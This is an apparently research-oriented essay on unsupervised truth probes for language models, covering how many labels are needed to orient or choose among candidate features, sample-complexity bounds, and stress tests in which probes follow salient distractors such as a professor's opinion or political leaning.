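Krestnikov set out to show that models favour the right answer more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. He tested false rules with 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants to store. In models with 86 million parameters, the right solution's share was 56%, 52%, 53% and 51%, so it didn't rise, and he withdrew the claim. The 56% result also shows that models sometimes favour the right answer over a single false rule. In his experiments, the preference for the right answer depended on whether the model could predict the error from the problem. This finding is narrower than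 "truth compresses better", and it comes from small models and mostly from one kind of mathematics.

Frequency had a much larger effect. Models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A prior learned from text could therefore easily favour a misconception over the truth if the misconception is both widespread and consistent.

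Real falsehoods, unlike most of Krestnikov's rules, have to fit with everything else in the training data. The belief about goldfish conflicts with reports of goldfish that remember their training for weeks, so a model that treats it as true needs extra bits to account for those reports. Qiu and colleagues use this to argue that pretrained models make most coherent falsehoods improbable, and they expect better reasoners to notice more of the conflicts. Researchers would have to measure how many bits the conflicts add, compared with the effect of the misconception's frequency. If people have already corrected the misconception, a researcher can write out the true and popular labellings and compare their lengths under a given model. This isn't possible for a misconception that everybody still believes, because nobody knows the true labelling.

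## How few labels would be enough

A handful of labels can settle the choice between solutions when consistency and a pretrained prior leave more than one candidate. The number needed depends on how much ambiguity remains after the unsupervised search.

### Finding the sign

Suppose a probe separates true from false on 80% of questions, but nobody knows which side is "true". A researcher labels 11 questions drawn at random and chooses the orientation that agrees with more of them. She chooses wrongly only if the correctly oriented probe errs on at least six of the 11:

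P(wrong sign) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11 ≈ 0.012

She therefore picks the wrong side about 1.2% of the time, or about 3.3% with seven labels. Weaker probes need more labels. To keep the risk near 5%, a probe with 70% accuracy needs 15 labels, one with 60% needs about 65, and one with 55% needs about 270.

Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples*, analysed the general problem. In their model, as the survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) explains it, each example first gets a class and then gets its features from that class's distribution. They assume that unlimited unlabelled data identify the two distributions, so that labels only have to show which distribution belongs to which class. With n labels, the excess error then shrinks roughly like

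[2√(η(1 − η)) × ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx]ⁿ

where η is the share of the first class and f₁ and f₂ are the two densities. The expression in brackets is 1 if the classes are equally common and their densities identical, and it falls as they overlap less. Each extra label multiplies the excess error by this number, which is why the title calls the value of labels exponential.

For example, suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The expression in brackets is then e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61. It rises to 0.73 if the researcher ignores the scores and counts only the probe's yes/no answers, which are right 84% of the time. Giving more weight to confident answers therefore makes five labels about as useful as eight with a simple majority.

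This speed depends on a large supply of unlabelled data. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), Castelli and Cover showed in 1996 that labelled and unlabelled examples improve the estimate at the same rate if only the share of each class is unknown. If the researcher also doesn't know which density belongs to which class, the error falls exponentially with n labels, but only if the number of unlabelled examples grows faster than eⁿ. Otherwise, the error in locating the classes, which shrinks much more slowly than the error in naming them, soon makes up most of the total.

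A commenter mentioned earlier worried that a model might store truth along a separate direction for each of ten topics, which would leave ten signs to find and 1,024 possible combinations. The survey describes a method by Rigollet that suits this case: each cluster of examples takes the majority label among its own labelled members. With 15 labels per topic and a probe that is 80% accurate on each topic, the vote picks the wrong sign for a given topic 0.4% of the time, so 150 labels would get all ten signs right with a probability of about 96%. The number of labels needed grows only slightly faster than the number of topics, even though each new topic doubles the number of combinations.

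### If the search found the wrong thing

These counts assume that the unlabelled search has divided the questions correctly and that labels are needed only to name the two sides. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) examines what happens when the assumed model of the data is wrong. It measures the ratio of the number of unlabelled examples to the smallest number of labelled ones that gives an equally good error bound. If the model is correct, this ratio is constant. If the model is wrong, the unlabelled estimate has an error that more data can't remove, so the ratio grows in proportion to the amount of unlabelled data. PCA on the film reviews with random words is an example, because a million more such reviews would only make the estimate of the direction for "Banana" and "Shed" more precise.

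Mey and Loog (2022) warn in *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, the published version of the survey, that adding unlabelled data can lower accuracy when a method's assumption fails. They also say it is unclear whether one can effectively verify such assumptions or must know in advance that they hold.

Combining labelled and unlabelled data may help less than one would hope. In *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023) proved that, for data from two normal distributions, no method that uses both kinds can improve on the best error rates of methods that use only one. The theorem leaves room for gains by a constant factor, and combined methods did sometimes do better on real data. For a truth probe, this suggests that if the unsupervised search finds truth, a few labels are enough to orient it, and if it finds a distractor,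 the researcher might as well train a probe on her labels.

### Choosing among candidate features

An unsupervised search might instead return a list of K candidate features, each already oriented. Suppose the best candidate is more accurate than every other by at least γ. The researcher labels n random questions, measures each candidate's accuracy on them, and keeps the most accurate one.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the risk of a mistake. It states that the average of n independent yes/no outcomes exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²), and the same bound applies to falling short. If the best candidate's measured accuracy is less than γ/2 too low, and no other candidate's is γ/2 or more too high, the best candidate wins. With t = γ/2, each of these K conditions fails with probability at most e^(−nγ²/2), so the chance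 that at least one fails is at most K times that. Setting this to a permitted failure probability δ gives

K × e^(−nγ²/2) ≤ δ, so n ≥ (2/γ²) × ln(K/δ)

With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, choosing among 20 candidates takes about 1,200 labels, and choosing among 1,000 takes about 2,000. The number of candidates, K, matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. If every candidate's sign were also undecided, K would double, which would add at most 139 labels. The accuracy gap, γ, matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of labels.

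Far fewer labels are enough if one candidate is exactly right and each of the others differs from it on 10% of questions. A wrong candidate then matches all n random labels with probability 0.9ⁿ, so n labels are enough if (K − 1) × 0.9ⁿ ≤ δ.

| Candidates | Labels if the gap is 0.1 | Labels if one candidate is exactly right | The same, with well-chosen questions, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 738 | 29 | 1 |
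| 20 | 1,199 | 57 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,981 | 94 | 10 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 3,372 | 161 | 20 |

The last column assumes that the researcher chooses which questions to label, which she can do because she sees every candidate's answers without any labels. If she labels a question on which the remaining candidates split evenly, she eliminates half of them, so five such questions reduce 20 candidates to one. If no question splits them evenly, labeling any question on which two candidates disagree still eliminates at least one, so 19 labels are always enough. The million candidates in the last row correspond to Roger's estimate that choosing among sums of twenty directions takes at least twenty bits. On Burns's more hopeful view, models have only a few truth-like features, so one to three labels might be enough.

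But a single mistaken label can eliminate the right candidate, and a real truth feature will not be right about everything. A more realistic case lies between the second and third columns. Suppose truth, as the model represents it, is right on 90% of questions and each rival on 80%. Truth alone is right on 15% of questions and the rival alone on 5%. The gap is still 0.1, but they agree on the other 80% of questions, which have no effect on the comparison, so it is much less noisy. By a normal approximation, 20 candidates then need about 150 random labels, and 1,000 candidates need about 290.

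This is where an unsupervised search could save labels. A linear probe on activations with 5,120 dimensions can express far more classifiers than any of these lists contains. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) discusses unfavourable distributions of data for which even an algorithm that knows the whole distribution needs labels in proportion to

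(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the permitted error and d measures how flexible the classifiers are. For a linear probe, d is about the number of dimensions, so an error of 10% could take on the order of 50,000 labels. This lower bound doesn't apply when a short list of classifiers comes close to matching all the others on the data, which is the situation that a successful search for candidate features would create. In practice, probes trained directly on labels often work with far fewer than 50,000, probably because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions.

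The bound can also use a prior over the candidates instead of their number. The penalty that Qiu and colleagues subtract from measured accuracy depends on a labelling's length in bits, which is log₂ K for K equally likely candidates. If truth has prior probability p, the same derivation gives (2/γ²) × ln(1/(pδ)) labels. A prior probability of one in four reduces the requirement to about 880 labels, however many candidates there are. If the prior makes a misconception likely and truth has a probability of only one in a million, the requirement is about 3,400. Labels can therefore outweigh even a very bad prior, as long as they come from questions on which the misconception and the truth differ.

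### A hundred labelled pictures

Experiments on disentanglement, the problem of separating the causes of a picture, show how well a few labels can work. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) returned to this problem in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, this time with 100 or 1,000 labelled examples. Each label lists the values of causes such as the object's shape, size and position. The impossibility theorem no longer applies because the researchers observe some of the causes directly.

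They first used the labels only to choose among models that had been trained without any. For each method and set of labels, they compared 36 models, covering six settings with six random seeds each, and scored each model's disentanglement on the labelled pictures. With 100 labels, two of the three scores generally agreed well with the results on 10,000 test pictures. The third was less reliable because it requires training a classifier for each cause, and in one dataset the type of object alone has 183 possible values. Using 1,000 labels instead of 100 did not improve the chosen models.

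The formula for choosing among candidates requires about 1,300 labels for 36 models with a gap of 0.1. The 100 labels were enough partly because each contains several values instead of a single yes or no, and partly because any of the good models would do, whereas the formula guarantees finding the best one.

Locatello and colleagues then trained new models on both the labels and the unlabelled pictures. With 100 labels, this worked better in 70.5% of trials than using the labels only to select a model. Both approaches beat a network trained on the labelled pictures alone. The study covered more than 52,000 models and four datasets.

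Inaccurate labels did little harm. The researchers tried rounding each cause to at most five values, replacing each value with a random one 10% of the time, and labelling only two causes. Training on the labels still beat selection in 64.8% of trials with 100 rounded labels and 67.5% with 100 noisy ones. When the labels covered only two causes, training and selection did equally well.

These results are encouraging for truth probes in one respect, because they show that a little outside information can distinguish between solutions that unlabelled data can't. But the labelled pictures were a random sample of the pictures the models had to handle, and the errors in the labels were random too. Locatello and colleagues point out that their approach doesn't always apply, for example when people can't interpret the observations. Researchers want unsupervised truth probes for questions like this,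 where people can't judge whether an answer is true.

### Labels that miss the disagreement

Two candidates might differ on 10% of all questions but on none that people can label. They would then have the same accuracy on the labelled questions, so the gap γ in the formula would be zero and no number of available labels would separate them.

In less extreme cases, the number of labels needed rises quickly as the candidates disagree on fewer of the examples we can label. For the next table, we again assume 20 candidates, one of them exactly right, and a 5% risk of failure.

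| Share of labellable questions on which each rival is wrong | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 |
| 1% | about 590 |
| 0.1% | about 5,900 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

A researcher needs far fewer labels if she labels only questions on which the candidates disagree, as long as someone can answer some of those questions. If nobody can answer any of them, she can still find the disagreements, but she can't get the labels that would show which candidate is right.

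Mistaken labels can be worse than missing ones. If labellers err at random on 10% of questions, an accuracy gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.08, and choosing among 20 candidates takes about 1,900 labels instead of 1,200. But if one candidate is "what people believe", and people are wrong about 2% of the questions they label, that candidate matches every label while a perfect truth probe matches only 98%. With 1,000 labels, the wrong candidate leads by about 20 questions, and adding more labels makes it more certain to be chosen.

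More labels are also needed when a dataset has few false claims. If 1% of the claims are false, a candidate that classifies every claim as true is 99% accurate, and 60 randomly chosen claims include a false one only 45% of the time. A 95% chance of exposing this candidate requires 299 random labels, and the general formula, with a gap of 0.01 and 20 candidates, gives about 120,000. It is better to label the claims that at least one candidate classifies as false.

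### Three stress tests

Labels on hard questions are scarce, so the obvious alternative is to use labels on easy ones, an approach called easy-to-hard generalisation. It has had some success. For example, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that truth probes trained with labels on simple statements carried over to harder multiple-choice questions.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets are too easy for such methods. In those datasets, no feature is more salient than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets without these advantages and gave each method unlabeled hard examples, labeled easy examples, and a pretrained model. They used Llama 3.1 8B to test the effects of more salient features and class imbalance,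 and Llama 3.1 70B to test unanswerable questions.

The easy examples were statements comparing the sizes of two numbers. In a preliminary test, adding other simple datasets made little difference. Canavan and colleagues used the easy labels in three ways:

- They trained an ordinary probe on the easy examples and applied it to the hard ones.
- They trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and the usual labelled loss on the easy ones.
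- They took 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components of the hard examples, and averaged their scores, giving more weight to the probes that did well on the easy examples.

For comparison, they combined the same probes without easy labels. In that version, each new probe counts positively if it agrees with the current combination on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. They also tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting the model. They used the test labels to choose the sign of the purely unsupervised probes, which favours those methods.

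In the maths test, each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to say whether the first was better. Canavan and colleagues chose one solution at random and added a remark that a professor had given the same answer. All the methods lost accuracy, most by more than ten percentage points. Most stayed within five points of their original accuracy when the chosen solution instead had extra punctuation, and within two when it was in the past or future tense. More salient features seem to reduce accuracy more, although Canavan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure salience separately.

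Two other datasets already contained competing features. One of them, LIAR, consists of political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly followed political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the combinations of principal components still followed political leaning more than accuracy. The probe trained only on comparisons of numbers did so too.

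Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites, and the question in the prompt was either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. When the question was about explicitness, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Combining principal components had helped on LIAR but did not help here. The easy labels don't seem to explain the success on LIAR, since combinations weighted without labels also worked there.

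Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. If every solution is wrong, the texts that call a solution right are all false and the texts that call it wrong are all true, so subtracting each group's mean should remove truth along with the final word. Yet CCS and PCA did at least roughly as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set. With only correct solutions, they did significantly worse, as expected.

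The researchers call the first result surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. Subtracting the mean removes only the average strength of the truth signal and leaves this variation, which lies along the same direction as the signal. If right solutions vary less in how convincing they are, that would also explain why the two results differ. A probe trained on the easy examples avoids the problem because it never uses the unbalanced set.

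**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good probe should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the value judgements. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

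where G stands for the scores on maths, P for those on politics, and μ for the average of each. This is 1 if all the political claims get the average maths score, and ½ if the scores for maths and politics have the same distribution. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores have two-thirds of the variance of the maths scores, so these methods were nearly as confident about values as about arithmetic, or separated the two subjects from each other.

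The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to tell maths from politics, while bootstrapping ranked the maths answers well but classified all politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of question differ more than is realistic, which made CCS's mistake easier. Bootstrapping's mistake would probably persist with a more realistic mixture. Labelled examples that are easily judged true or false don't help with that mistake, because they include none on which the probe should be unsure.

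The study tested neither fine-tuning nor consistency requirements stricter than those of CCS and bootstrapping, so its negative results apply only to simple uses of easy labels.

### Do easy labels pick the right candidate?

Easy labels aren't enough to rule out a probe that follows the professor's opinion, even though its accuracy should be only about 50% on comparisons of two numbers, where he gives no opinion. A simplified calculation, not taken from a published source, shows why.

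As before, let a (±1) be the right answer and v (±1) the distractor, here the professor's opinion. On a hard question, a probe gives the two texts of a pair scores of s and −s, where

s = at + vx

and t and x measure how strongly the probe responds to truth and to the professor. On an easy question there is no professor, so s = at. Consider a probe with t = 4 and x = 10. On the easy questions it is always right, with a confidence of σ(4) ≈ 98%. On the hard questions its scores are ±14 or ±6, so it has a CCS loss close to zero and always agrees with the professor. The sum of the CCS loss and the labelled loss is therefore almost zero for a probe that tracks truth on every easy question and the professor on every hard one.

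The same thing can happen to a probe trained only on easy examples. Those examples don't penalise the probe for responding to the professor, so it may do so by accident. If the professor's direction is three times as long as truth's in the activations, the probe fails on hard questions once its weight along the professor's direction exceeds a third of its weight along truth's. This could also be why a probe trained on numbers ended up following political leaning. LIAR is difficult for another reason too, because its claims are hard to check without sources and an 8-billion-parameter model may represent their accuracy only faintly.

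Selecting among separate candidates avoids this accident if one of them responds to truth alone. But Canavan and colleagues weight each probe in proportion to e^(AUROC/0.1), which gives a perfect probe only 148 times the weight of one at chance level. If one of 256 probes is perfect on the easy examples and the rest are at chance level, the perfect one gets 37% of the total weight. The others can override it on hard questions if they respond to the same salient distractor. Choosing only the best probe would solve this but would not break ties among candidates that are perfect on the easy questions.

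If researchers know about a distractor, such as a professor's opinion, they can make better use of easy labels by adding the professor's opinion, chosen at random, to the easy questions too. A probe with t = 4 and x = 10 would then be wrong on half of those questions, and a few labels would rule it out. If a truth probe is right on 80% of them and a professor probe on 50%, independently, researchers can choose between the two with a 5% risk of error by labeling about a dozen at random. They don't need labels on the hard questions, and the distractor doesn't have to be less salient than truth.

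Labels on easy questions can't distinguish truth from some distractors. People answer these questions correctly, so "true" and "what informed people believe" get the same labels on all of them. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that more of these labels would help. It studies learning from labels on one distribution of questions (the source) to do well on another (the target), and finds that the best achievable performance is similar to what one gets by ignoring one of the two sets of labels. If the source labels are useless, adding more of them doesn't make up for having no target labels.

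The feature that easy labels select has often remained accurate on harder questions, as it did in the quirky models. But those models had learned Bob's errors in fine-tuning, and the probes were trained on Alice's answers, where Bob's errors differ from the truth, so the labels could exclude Bob's beliefs. Labels on number comparisons can't exclude experts' beliefs this way, because experts get number comparisons right.

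Labels are more informative when they come from questions that people used to get wrong and have since settled. One label on whether goldfish forget everything within seconds is evidence against "what most people believe", and a few more like it would rule that explanation out. The labels would still fit "what the best-informed people believe", because those people supplied them.
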